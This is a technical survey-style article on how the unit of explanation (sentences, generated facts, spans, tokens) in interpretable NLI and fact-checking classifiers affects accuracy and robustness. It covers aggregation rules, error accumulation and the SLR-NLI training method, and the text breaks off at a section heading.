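# The unit of explanation in interpretable text classifiers: what sentences, facts, spans and tokens cost in accuracy and robustness

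## Units of explanation and how a classifier can use them

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories. For example, it might label film reviews as positive or negative, or factual claims as supported or refuted. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which return a label without a reason. An interpretable text classifier also returns a rationale, the part of the input offered as the reason for the label.

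The unit of explanation is the smallest piece of text that an explanation can point to (several papers use the word "atom"). Whoever builds an interpretable classifier has to decide how small this unit may be. A rationale can consist of whole sentences, single facts, spans of a few words, or tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input. If the unit is large, the reader has to work out which part of it mattered. Small units can split a statement into pieces that mean little on their own, and the classifier may lose accuracy or fall back on matching words.

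Most direct comparisons of units come from natural language inference (NLI). An NLI example consists of two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if it does neither. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) uses a pair about a man in a black wetsuit who walks out of the water. The hypothesis adds that he is carrying a surfboard, which the premise neither implies nor rules out, so the label is neutral because of three words in the hypothesis.

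The line between neutral and contradiction depends partly on convention. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event, and neutral if they may describe different events.

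### One premise, divided four ways

*Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2023) and *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025) use the same example. The premise describes the Ottawa Sun, a daily tabloid in Ottawa published by Sun Media. It started in 1983 as the "Ottawa Sunday Herald", and Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation acquired it in 1988. Postmedia bought the Sun Media papers in April 2015. The hypothesis is "Toronto Sun Publishing acquired the Ottawa Sun in the late nineties". The correct label is contradiction, because the acquisition took place in 1988.

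| Unit | What the premise becomes | What an explanation could point to |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Four sentences | The whole third sentence, which covers both the 1983 founding and the 1988 sale |
| Generated fact | Six short statements from a language model | "The Ottawa Sun was acquired by (then) Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation in 1988" |
| Fact span | Six stretches of the original wording | The clause that ends "Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation in 1988" |
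| Token | About fifty words, and somewhat more tokens | For instance "acquired" and "1988" |

The sentence includes a founding date that has no bearing on the hypothesis. It also begins with "It", so anyone who sees the sentence alone has to guess which newspaper it describes. A generated fact, a short statement that a language model writes to give one piece of information from the text, solves this by naming the newspaper. But the model's wording can depart from the text. One of the facts that Stacey and colleagues (2023) print gives the publisher as "Sun Media Toronto", where the premise has only "Sun Media".

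They also show the language model the hypothesis and ask it for one more fact. In the Ottawa Sun example, this hypothesis-conditioned fact repeats the fact about the 1988 sale in almost the same words. In other examples, it can combine details that the ordinary list spreads over several facts.

A fact span is a stretch of the original text that expresses one fact. Pronouns such as "it" stay unresolved, but a reader can find the span in the premise and check it. Tokens mark the most exact location but depend most on context. For example, "1988" can't contradict anything without the surrounding words that establish what happened that year.

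In the dataset the example comes from, a premise has on average 3.0 sentences and 4.7 generated facts (Stacey et al., 2023), and is about 54 words long (Popovič and Färber). Moving from sentences to facts therefore increases the number of units by about half, while moving from facts to tokens increases it more than tenfold.

### Three ways for a unit to enter a model

Classifiers can use units of the same size in different ways. Published systems follow three designs, which differ in how much their explanations can guarantee.

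A unit-by-unit classifier judges each unit and then derives the label from those judgments by a fixed rule. In the Ottawa Sun example, the model pairs every fact with the hypothesis and classifies each pair. The system of Stacey and colleagues (2023) labelled the 1988 fact and its hypothesis-conditioned counterpart as contradictions and every other fact as neutral, so the rule gave the label contradiction. They call the approach atomic inference and attach two conditions to it: each judgment must be a definite decision, not a score to average, and the model must make it without access to the rest of the text being divided. The explanation therefore cannot diverge from the prediction, because the rule uses only these judgments. This guarantee does not extend to the judgments themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that the model's reasons for judging a particular fact as it did remain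 as obscure as in any neural network. The classifier also cannot make an inference that needs two facts together unless one unit contains both.

A select-then-predict model selects part of the input and classifies from that part alone. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) describes it as two modules. The "rationalizer" R receives the input x and produces a mask z = R(x), which has a zero or a one for each sentence or each token. The "predictor" C receives only the units marked with a one and outputs the label, ŷ = C(z ⊙ x), where ⊙ blanks out the units marked with a zero. Both modules can learn from the labels alone, without anyone marking the important passages.

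In the newspaper example, such a model might keep the third sentence and drop the other three. If it kept two sentences, the predictor could combine them, which a unit-by-unit classifier cannot do. The weak point is the selection. The predictor does not receive the discarded text, but the rationalizer does, so that text can still affect the prediction by influencing which sentences are kept. The mask does not record why the rationalizer selected those sentences.

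In rationale supervision, people or another model mark the units that matter in the training examples, and the classifier learns from these marks as well as the labels. Chen and colleagues built a version in which one network predicts both the label and whether a person would mark each sentence or token. Training reduces the errors in both predictions. A designer could mark the 1988 sentence and hope that the network learns to attend to dates of sale. But any word in a new text can still affect the label, and no mechanism makes the label depend on the predicted marks.

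Some systems combine these designs. Chen and colleagues also train a select-then-predict model on human marks. Popovič and Färber apply a fixed rule to judgments on spans, but their network processes the whole premise before it judges any span, so neighbouring text can affect each judgment. The judgments are therefore not as separate as atomic inference requires, though a reader can still trace each contradiction or entailment to a span.

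### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it shows what determined the prediction, and plausible if it matches what people would mark as the reason. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two, giving the example of a classifier with a text generator attached. The generator learns from explanations that people wrote, so it produces convincing prose, but nothing guarantees that the prose describes what the classifier did.

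In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier can often choose the right label without seeing the premise. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, trained a network on hypotheses alone, and it still labelled 66% of test pairs correctly, where guessing would get about 33%. Certain words help predict the label; "sleeping", for example, occurs mostly in contradictions. Suppose a classifier that relies on such words is given a premise about a man inspecting a uniform and the hypothesis that the man is sleeping. It answers "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping". An attached generator then explains that nobody can inspect a uniform while asleep, which is sensible but misdescribes how the classifier chose its label.

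The Ottawa Sun example is the opposite case. When Stacey and colleagues (2023) applied an ordinary NLI model to each fact separately, it correctly labelled the 1988 sale a contradiction, but it also gave that label to Postmedia's 2015 purchase. No careful reader would do so, because a purchase in 2015 does not rule out an earlier one. The explanation reports the model's judgment faithfully, and its implausibility is useful because it exposes a mistake that the correct final label would have hidden.

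*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, scores agreement with people separately from faithfulness. Agreement is easier to measure. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests can lead to different conclusions.

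### Familiar data, unfamiliar data and the datasets

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier labels correctly. In-distribution accuracy is measured on examples from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy on examples from a different source. Testing on a different source shows whether the classifier learned the task or patterns specific to the training source.

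A classifier's accuracy on text from a new source depends a good deal on how different that source is from its training data. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, trained a model on five genres of English. Its accuracy was 72.3% on those genres and 72.1% on five new ones. On an older NLI dataset of photo captions, it scored 60.7%, 26 points below the 86.7% reached by the same design trained on captions.

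These datasets recur in the comparisons of units:

- SNLI, from Bowman and colleagues, has 570,152 pairs. The premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each label.
- e-SNLI adds highlighted words and written explanations to SNLI. For neutral pairs, Camburu and colleagues let workers highlight words only in the hypothesis, so agreement with these highlights is partly agreement with the instructions.
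- MNLI is the corpus of Williams and colleagues: 433,000 pairs from ten genres, with "matched" and "mismatched" test sets for familiar and new genres.
- ANLI, by Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, contains the Ottawa Sun pair. Over three rounds, workers wrote hypotheses meant to fool the strongest available model, about premises of several sentences.
- ConTRoL, by Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Inference in Context*, takes 8,325 pairs from verbal reasoning exams. Its premises average 452 words, and many answers require several sentences at once.
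- RTE, as Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled it, combines older entailment challenges built on news and Wikipedia text. It has two classes, entailment and not entailment.
- WNLI, also part of GLUE, replaces an ambiguous pronoun with a candidate noun and asks whether the original sentence entails the result. It has two classes and only 146 test examples.
- HANS, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, consists of template sentences that test whether a model relies on shallow cues such as shared words.

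One HANS pair has the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, yet the premise does not imply it. The two classes are entailment and non-entailment, and a prediction of neutral or contradiction counts as non-entailment. Half the pairs belong to each class, so random guessing scores 50% on average. A classifier that relies only on shared words also scores 50%, because it answers entailment every time. Reliance on shared words therefore cannot fully explain a score well below 50%, since the classifier must also be failing on pairs where that shortcut gives the right answer.

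McCoy and colleagues found that the language model BERT did well on MNLI but got every HANS pair wrong in which the subject and object trade places. MNLI has few training examples that would discourage a model from treating word overlap as entailment. By their count, complete overlap goes with entailment in 2,158 training examples and with non-entailment in only 261.

The floor differs on other datasets. Guessing scores a third on ANLI, which has three balanced labels. On WNLI, one of the models that Stacey and colleagues (2023) trained answered entailment every time and scored 43.7%, so always answering non-entailment would have scored 56.3%. Their ordinary classifier scored 59.6%, which is only slightly better. WNLI results therefore need cautious reading, and percentages from different datasets are not directly comparable.

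### Why the evidence comes from small encoders

Nearly all of these experiments use encoders, networks that turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the result to a small classification layer. Encoders label text rather than generate it. BERT's base version has 110 million parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). DeBERTa, a later encoder, has 184 million in its base version and 304 million in its large one.

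In 2023 such a model could still roughly match far larger ones on accuracy. After training on ANLI, DeBERTa-base scored 58.5% on it, against 59.4% for GPT-3.5-turbo, which worked from a few examples in its prompt. Much stronger language models have since replaced GPT-3.5, and the main reason to use encoders is now efficiency. Popovič and Färber note that encoders are much lighter than generative models and are still used for many classification tasks for this reason. Encoders also need little enough computation that researchers can rebuild the classifier around each kind of unit and train every version ten times, as both groups did to average out chance differences between runs. These experiments did not test whether the same ranking of units would hold for today's large language models.

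## How judgments on units are combined into one label

In natural language inference, the fixed rule that a unit-by-unit classifier needs depends on which of the two texts the designer has divided.

### The two rule sets

Stacey and colleagues (2022) divide the hypothesis. Their model compares each span of it with the whole premise and gives the span two scores between 0 and 1, one for contradiction and one for neutral. A score above 0.5 counts as a finding. The label then follows in three steps:

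1. If the premise contradicts any span, the label is contradiction.
2. Otherwise, if any span is neutral, the label is neutral.
3. Otherwise, the label is entailment.

The surfboard hypothesis has four spans: "a man", "in a wetsuit", "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard". The premise implies the first three and neither implies nor contradicts the fourth. Since one span is neutral and none is a contradiction, step 2 labels the whole hypothesis neutral.

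Stacey and colleagues (2023) divide the premise and compare each piece of it with the whole hypothesis. The steps change:

1. If any unit contradicts the hypothesis, the label is contradiction.
2. Otherwise, if any unit entails the hypothesis, the label is entailment.
3. Otherwise, the label is neutral.

Popovič and Färber reuse this framework for the spans they extract from the premise.

Fact-checking systems usually divide the claim, which serves as the hypothesis, into smaller statements called subclaims, and many of these systems use only two labels. For example, *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim as true only if every subclaim is true. This is the rule for a divided hypothesis, except that contradiction and neutral are merged into one negative label.

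### Why the default label differs

If no unit triggers step 1 or step 2, the label is entailment when the hypothesis was divided and neutral when the premise was divided. The defaults differ because the hypothesis is the claim being tested and the premise is the evidence for or against it.

A hypothesis is a list of assertions, and the premise entails the hypothesis exactly when it entails every assertion. The model therefore predicts entailment unless it finds an assertion that the premise does not entail.

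A premise is a list of facts, most of which may be irrelevant to a given hypothesis. In the Ottawa Sun example, the founding of the newspaper neither supports nor rules out a sale in the late nineties. That fact is neutral, but a single relevant fact is enough to determine the label. If no fact is relevant, the premise leaves the hypothesis open and the label is neutral.

Swapping the rules gives wrong labels. Under the premise rules, the span "a man" alone would make the whole surfboard hypothesis an entailment. Under the hypothesis rules, the statement that the Ottawa Sun started in 1983 would be neutral, because the fact about Postmedia's purchase in 2015 does not imply it.

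Both rule sets give contradiction priority, but for different reasons. When the hypothesis is divided, one false assertion makes the whole hypothesis false, however many of the others are unproven. When the premise is divided, one fact can't entail the hypothesis while another contradicts it, unless the premise is inconsistent. If the model predicts both, at least one judgment is wrong, and the rule chooses contradiction.

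The default also determines how the label is affected when the division leaves something out. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, checked 50 lists of facts that a language model had written from SNLI hypotheses, and found one incomplete list. The hypothesis was "The man and woman are going to a movie in the city", and no fact placed the movie in the city. Omitting a unit from a hypothesis makes an entailment label more likely, because there is one fewer assertion that the premise could contradict or fail to support. Neutral becomes more likely when the missing unit is from the premise, which makes missing facts a concern for the generated-fact system of Stacey and colleagues (2023).

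### How errors accumulate

Under these rules a single wrong judgment can change the label, so the number of units matters. Suppose the model wrongly reports a contradiction on a fraction e of the units that contain none. The chance that one unit passes without such a false alarm is 1 − e. If the errors on n units are independent, all n units pass with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

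1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Division of a short paragraph | Number of units n | Chance of at least one false alarm if e = 2% | Value of e that would keep this chance at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 3 | 6% | 3.5% |
| Facts | 5 | 10% | 2.1% |
| Tokens | 80 | 80% | 0.13% |

A classifier that is usable on sentences would be useless on tokens if it had the same error rate per unit. The token classifier would need about one-sixteenth the false-alarm rate per unit to match the fact classifier.

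The default label is the most prone to error, because it is assigned only when no unit triggers another label. When the premise is divided, the default is neutral, and a single false contradiction or false entailment overturns it. With five facts and a 2% rate for each kind of error, there are ten chances for an error on a neutral example, and the same formula gives an 18% chance that it is labeled wrongly.

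Extra units can also give the model more chances to catch a real contradiction. If two units contain the contradiction and the model overlooks it in each with probability m, it overlooks both with probability m², provided its errors are independent. Small units can also make a fault easier to see.

Zhang, Roy and Yang (2027), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, observed this trade-off with three language models that checked database queries and rejected a query if any block of it looked wrong. Splitting queries into an average of 7.9 blocks, instead of checking them whole, raised recall (the share of faulty queries rejected) by 27 to 35 percentage points and lowered specificity (the share of correct queries accepted) by 29 to 35 points.

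The 80% figure for tokens assumes independent errors, but errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together. An encoder computes each token's representation from the tokens around it, so neighbours share much of their information. An error on "acquired" in the clause about the 1988 sale will probably come with an error on "1988". Suppose the 80 tokens form eight groups of ten, and all the tokens in a group always err together. There are then only eight independent chances of a false alarm, and the probability of at least one falls to 15%. If all 80 tokens always erred together, it would be 2%.

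So 80% is pessimistic for errors that tend to cluster. The true rate can't be calculated from the error rate per token alone and has to be measured on whole examples.

Judgments on facts and sentences can be dependent too. Stacey and colleagues (2023) note that repeating a fact should do no harm, since the model should judge two facts with identical information in the same way. A list of ten facts that contains five duplicates would then carry the same risk of error as the five distinct facts alone.

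### Evidence spread over several units

A model that judged every unit correctly would still get some labels wrong, because the rules have no step that combines information from two units. One premise in Stacey and colleagues' (2023) data describes an album by the singer Marina Prior, and the hypothesis is "The album hit number 23 in 1992". One generated fact gives the release date, November 1992, and another gives the highest chart position, number 23. Neither contains both the year and the position, so the model would correctly judge each one neutral, and the rule would return neutral.

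When a premise is divided into facts, the entailment step is sound but incomplete. If one fact entails the hypothesis, the whole premise does too, but several facts may also entail it together when none does alone. Stacey and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this limit. They found that strong performance on ANLI did not require reasoning across facts, but expect that other datasets could differ. ConTRoL is an obvious candidate because its exam questions draw on several sentences.

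The usual remedy is to add larger units. The hypothesis-conditioned fact for the album combines the release date and chart position in one statement. The 2022 system judges combinations of neighbouring spans, such as "walks out of the water carrying a surfboard", as well as the individual spans. However, each added unit is another chance for a false alarm, and the explanation is less precise when a large unit decides the label.

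Dividing the hypothesis can also lose information. For example, the premise "Only one of the brothers Tom and Ben came to dinner" contradicts the hypothesis "Tom and Ben came to dinner". But the premise leaves open whether Tom came and whether Ben came, so both units are neutral and the rule returns neutral. The entailment step is exact for a divided hypothesis, but the contradiction step can miss conflicts that arise only when two assertions are combined.

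Splitting a text may also drop a connection between its parts. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on splitting claims for fact-checking, discusses the sentence "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline," which splits into one claim about the crash and one about the website. Neither claim states that the crash caused the outage, so a checker could confirm both even if the outage had another cause. The second claim also lacks a time, which makes it harder to check on its own. The exact rule for entailment holds only if the units together mean the same as the original, which is hard to guarantee. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covers that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split into atoms.

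### What the hypothesis rules cost on SNLI

*Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) tested how much the hypothesis rules reduce accuracy. A trained model split the 9,824 hypotheses of the SNLI test set into facts, and four existing NLI models judged each fact against the premise. All four were 0.61 to 0.79 percentage points less accurate than when they judged whole hypotheses. The most accurate, a DeBERTa-base model, fell from 92.38% to 91.65%.

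Accuracy fell by only 0.73 points overall, but 8,767 of the hypotheses (89.2%) contain only one fact, and judging these fact by fact is almost the same task as judging them whole. If accuracy on them did not change, the entire drop came from the other 1,057 hypotheses (10.8% of the test set), whose accuracy must have fallen by 0.73 / 0.108, or about 7 points. Overall accuracy on a dataset of mostly one-fact hypotheses is therefore a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost by splitting hypotheses that contain several facts.

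Huang concludes that the standard rule would often give the wrong label even if a model judged every fact perfectly. The experiment does not show this, because all the judgments came from imperfect models whose mistakes are enough to explain a loss of this size.

### Training on facts and adding up probabilities

Huang then tried to repair the loss in two ways: training models on single facts, and replacing the rule.

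The training set has 625,281 premise-fact pairs. Facts from an entailed hypothesis can inherit its label, because a premise that entails the whole also entails each part. But a contradiction or neutral label does not show which fact is responsible. Huang therefore used an existing NLI model to pick out neutral and contradicted facts, retrieved more neutral facts from other examples, and had a language model write new contradictions by changing one or two elements of an entailed fact.

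Huang replaces the three steps with a sum of probabilities. The model gives each fact a probability for entailment, neutral and contradiction. The system sums each label's probabilities over all the facts and chooses the label with the largest total.

Huang compared models trained on facts with models trained on ordinary SNLI examples, using summing in both conditions. For the smallest version of DeBERTa, training on facts raised accuracy from 84.2% to 85.9% on two-fact hypotheses and from 76.5% to 86.6% on three-fact hypotheses. BERT and a third encoder, ELECTRA, gained 7 to 8 points on the three-fact cases. On the 25 four-fact cases, each model labelled 22 correctly after ordinary training, but the three models labelled only 18, 19 and 16 correctly after training on facts. Huang attributes this drop to the scarcity of such examples. A change of three to six answers out of 25 is weak evidence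 of a real decline, and it is still unknown whether the gains extend beyond three facts.

Huang also compared summing with the hard rule, meaning the three steps applied to definite decisions, and with direct classification of the whole hypothesis. On two-fact hypotheses, the hard rule reached 77.1%, summing 80.6% and direct classification 88.4%. The following counts for the 149 three-fact hypotheses, worked out from Huang's percentages, show where the errors fall:

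| Method | Entailments correct (of 29) | Neutrals correct (of 76) | Contradictions correct (of 44) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | 6 | 66 | 44 | 77.9% |
| Summed probabilities | 13 | 72 | 38 | 82.6% |
| Whole hypothesis | 20 | 72 | 41 | 89.3% |

As the derivation predicts, the hard rule caught every contradiction, but it also reported 18 that did not exist and recognised only 6 of 29 entailments. Summing recovered some entailments but missed six real contradictions. On the four-fact cases, the accuracies were 36%, 52% and 72%, in the same order, and the hard rule missed all 12 entailments.

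Huang calls summing and direct classification comparable on two and three facts, but summing scores 7 to 8 points lower in these figures. Its accuracy here is 80.6% and 82.6%, while Huang's main results list 85.9% and 86.6% for what appears to be the same model with summing. Huang doesn't explain the difference, so it is safer to compare methods within one set of figures than across the two.

Accumulated errors explain only part of the hard rule's weakness. On one-fact hypotheses, the model recognised 90.6% of entailments. Three independent judgments of that quality would all be correct 74% of the time (0.906³), but the actual rate was 21%. The model must have judged the individual facts from longer hypotheses much less reliably than it judged short hypotheses.

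### What summing does to the explanation

Summing also changes what we can claim from an explanation. In one of Huang's examples, the premise describes men in a courtyard who are reading books or talking, and the hypothesis is "Men are throwing books and talking outside in a courtyard". The premise contradicts "Men are throwing books" but entails the other two facts, that men are talking outside and that they are in a courtyard.

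Suppose the model gives the throwing fact a probability of 0.8 for contradiction and 0.1 for entailment, and gives each of the other two facts 0.95 for entailment. Summing returns entailment, because its total is 2.0 and the total for contradiction is at most 0.9, even though the model confidently identified the contradiction. The hard rule returns contradiction and identifies the fact responsible.

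Summing the judgments lets two true parts of a hypothesis outweigh a false one. This protects the label against a single doubtful judgment, but it is logically wrong, because one false part is enough to refute a hypothesis. A reader can still repeat the addition and see how much each fact contributed, but can't assume that a contradicted fact made the label a contradiction, or that an entailment label means the model accepted every fact. This is the practical reason why Stacey and colleagues (2023) require atomic inference to use definite decisions.

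In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise while training a model to split claims. They combined the probabilities that the subclaims are true with a geometric mean, which multiplies m probabilities and takes the m-th root. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43, because the one very doubtful subclaim pulls the score down further. They used this score only as a training signal, as an alternative to a strict rule. In tests on individual sentences and short passages, they required support for every subclaim.

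A language model can also replace the fixed rule. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a language model receives the original claim, the subclaims, the evidence and the predicted labels, then chooses the final label. Such a model could combine evidence from several subclaims, but it could also ignore all of the judgments, in which case they would not explain the final label.

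### Why single facts can be harder to judge

Large language models also have trouble judging facts consistently with whole examples. Srikanth and Rudinger tested six models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 1,000 SNLI examples. Each model labelled the whole example and then judged facts from the hypothesis one at a time. The researchers counted only facts that the model accepted as following from the hypothesis, so that inconsistencies could not be attributed to a bad division of the hypothesis into facts.

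A model counted as consistent on an example if its label for the whole agreed with its labels for the facts. The label "entailment" required every fact to be entailed, "contradiction" required at least one contradicted fact, and "neutral" required at least one neutral fact and no contradicted ones. Consistency ranged from 74.4% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 87.9% for GPT-4o. It was lower on examples that the model labelled wrongly, so disagreement between the whole and the facts can warn of an error. But the warning is unreliable, because GPT-4o was still consistent on 75% of the examples it got wrong.

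When Srikanth and Rudinger derived the label from the facts instead, every model was 2.3 to 8.5 points less accurate than on whole examples. GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate model on whole examples, fell the most, from 89.8% to 81.3%.

They looked through 50 of GPT-4o's inconsistent examples for causes, and found several that concern the facts themselves:

- Generated facts can have unusual grammar. A sentence such as "the thing the person is eating is a sandwich" is rare in the data that models have learned from.
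- Some facts use a more general word than the premise, such as "person" for "man", and models sometimes stumble over the difference.
- Splitting a sentence can hide that the hypothesis and the premise refer to the same person or thing.
- Crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to express a particular label clearly. A single fact often carries only a weak hint of that label, and the hints add up only when the facts stand together.

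The last cause is a particular problem for small units. A reader who sees the whole hypothesis can combine several weak signals, but a hard rule turns each one into a yes or no before combining them. Better judgments on clear-cut facts would not recover the information this loses.

### The best size depends on the judge

Whether larger units are better depends on the model that judges them. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) split claims into facts, usually two to four per claim, and required the source document to support all of them. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, and the results for specialised fact-checking models were mixed. Splitting multiplied the time and cost by two to four, so they advised against it until it clearly improves accuracy.

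Lu and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They took single facts from statements that ChatGPT and the search assistant Perplexity had written about people and topics, and merged them into groups of two, four and so on up to sixteen. They also split single facts further, which produced near-empty statements such as "String exists". Three language models judged the statements at every size, with different kinds of help. Lu and colleagues measured each model's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". Across the conditions, confidence correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88).

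The best unit size varied by model. With passages from a database as evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident on single facts. An older 7-billion-parameter Llama model did best with two facts, and a 3-billion-parameter T5 model trained for fact-checking did best with four. Splitting claims the same way for every model therefore suits some models better than others.

Lu and colleagues used this finding to train a small network that decides whether to split a statement further, with the change in the judge's confidence as its reward. On Perplexity's claims with two or four facts, accuracy was on average 12 points higher than with existing ways of splitting. On ChatGPT's claims, which were more complex and harder to verify, confidence improved without a matching gain in accuracy. For four-fact ChatGPT claims with retrieved evidence, accuracy was 65%, compared with 81%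 to 89% for the four fixed ways of splitting. Training the network to raise the judge's confidence can evidently lead it to choose units that the judge labels wrongly but with high confidence.

Magomere and colleagues trained a model to split texts into subclaims, using both the correctness of the final label and a separate check on the subclaims' quality. Across six test settings, it produced an average of 8.1 subclaims per text, compared with 22.9 for an older prompt that asks for the smallest possible facts and 1.7 for the method of Lu and colleagues. It also scored highest on macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label, with 71.8 against about 66 for both of the others. This difference can't be attributed to the number of subclaims alone, because the systems also used different language models and the older prompt involved no training.

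## Dividing the hypothesis into spans

A hypothesis in SNLI is usually one short sentence, so using smaller units means dividing that sentence into spans. *Logical Reasoning with Span Predictions* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the paper with the surfboard example, does this with a system called SLR-NLI (Span Logical Reasoning). The system classifies each span separately and applies the rules for a divided hypothesis. Its accuracy on SNLI is less than half a percentage point below an ordinary classifier's, while earlier systems of this kind were several points behind.

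### From a sentence to a set of spans

SLR-NLI splits the hypothesis at its noun phrases. Each span consists of a noun phrase and any text between it and the previous one, so the surfboard hypothesis has four spans, from "a man" to "carrying a surfboard".

The best place to divide the hypothesis can depend on the premise, and some meanings depend on several spans together. SLR-NLI therefore also evaluates longer spans, made by joining two or three neighbouring ones. The surfboard hypothesis has four basic spans, three pairs and two triples, so SLR-NLI evaluates nine spans in total.

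For each judgment, BERT encodes the whole premise and one span, while a mask hides the rest of the hypothesis. When the model judges "carrying a surfboard", for example, it has no access to the words "a man". BERT returns a list of numbers, hᵢ, that represents the premise and span i together.

Stacey and colleagues state that the model never trains or predicts on a full premise and hypothesis. But joining three neighbouring spans would recreate the whole hypothesis when it has only two or three basic spans. Whether their statement holds for such short hypotheses depends on how the program handles them.

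### Training span scores without span labels

SNLI has one label per pair and none for individual spans. SLR-NLI learns to judge spans anyway, using two small networks called attention layers, one that detects neutral spans and one that detects contradictions. Both work from the same hᵢ and have the same structure. Each layer gives span i a score between 0 and 1:

sᵢ = σ(W₂ tanh(W₁hᵢ + b₁) + b₂)

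The W and b terms are numbers that the model learns, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ = sᵢ / Σₖ sₖ

A separate part of the model computes a second number for each span, the logit ℓᵢ, which can be positive or negative. The weights combine the logits into one value for the whole example:

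L = Σᵢ aᵢℓᵢ

Training then reduces two errors. Here y is 1 if the example should contain a span of the kind that the layer detects, and 0 if it should not:

Sentence loss = (σ(W₃L + b₃) − y)²

Span loss = (maxᵢ sᵢ − y)²

The total loss for a layer is the sum of the two. The span loss uses only the largest score. If y is 1, training raises that score towards 1, and the others can stay low. If y is 0, training lowers whichever score is largest at each step.

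The example's label determines y for each layer:

| Label of the example | Neutral layer | Contradiction layer |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | y = 0 | y = 0 |
| Neutral | y = 1 | y = 0 |
| Contradiction | Not trained on this example | y = 1 |

The neutral layer skips contradictions because a contradicted hypothesis may also contain a neutral span, and the label doesn't indicate whether it does.

The invented scores below show the calculation for the surfboard example, whose label is neutral. For brevity, the table leaves out the five joined spans. The calculation uses W₃ = 1 and b₃ = 0.

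| Span | Neutral score | Neutral weight | Neutral logit | Contradiction score | Contradiction weight | Contradiction logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a man | 0.10 | 0.083 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −3 |
| in a wetsuit | 0.10 | 0.083 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −3 |
| walks out of the water | 0.20 | 0.167 | −1.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −2 |
| carrying a surfboard | 0.80 | 0.667 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −1 |

In the neutral layer, the weighted logits add up to 1.25, and σ(1.25) is 0.78. Since y is 1, the sentence loss is (0.78 − 1)² = 0.05 and the span loss is (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04. In the contradiction layer, the logits add up to −1.6, and σ(−1.6) is 0.17. Here y is 0, so the sentence loss is 0.03 and the span loss is 0.09. The largest of the four losses comes from the contradiction score of 0.30 for "carrying a surfboard", which training will lower.

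This example alone doesn't identify the surfboard as the neutral part. The model could satisfy the span loss equally well by giving "a man" a high neutral score. But "a man" also occurs in many entailed hypotheses, where training would penalise a high neutral score, so the model has to learn the correct assignment from many examples together.

At test time, SLR-NLI applies the rules only to the scores. It discards the logits and the value L, because L mixes information from all the spans and could not show which one was responsible for the label. In the example, no contradiction score reaches the threshold of 0.5 but one neutral score does, so the label is neutral. Stacey and colleagues kept the sentence loss in training because they found it improved the span judgments.

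Joined spans make the explanation less direct, since "walks out of the water carrying a surfboard" would probably be neutral as well. SLR-NLI therefore reports a joined span as responsible for the label only if no shorter span inside it triggered the same finding. The model tended to rely on the joined spans, so in one variant the researchers hid all of them in a random 10% of training examples to make it learn from the short ones. Accuracy on whole examples remained at 90.33%.

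### Adding human highlights

The words that people highlighted in e-SNLI can supply some of the missing span labels. If a span contains every highlighted word of the hypothesis, Stacey and colleagues give that span the label of the whole example. They then add a third loss to each layer:

Highlight loss = 0.1 × Σᵢ pᵢ(sᵢ − y)²

Here pᵢ is 1 if span i contains the full highlight and 0 otherwise. If a worker highlighted "surfboard", the extra loss applies only to "carrying a surfboard" and the two joined spans that include it.

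The researchers used only highlights that formed one unbroken stretch of the hypothesis, because only these consistently matched the desired span labels. A worker who highlights two separate places may mean that each is neutral by itself, or that they matter only in combination. The highlights do not distinguish these cases, and a span covering both places would also include the unhighlighted words between them.

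The highlights raised accuracy on SNLI from 90.33% to 90.49%. They matter more for individual span judgments than for the final label.

### Earlier systems based on words and phrases

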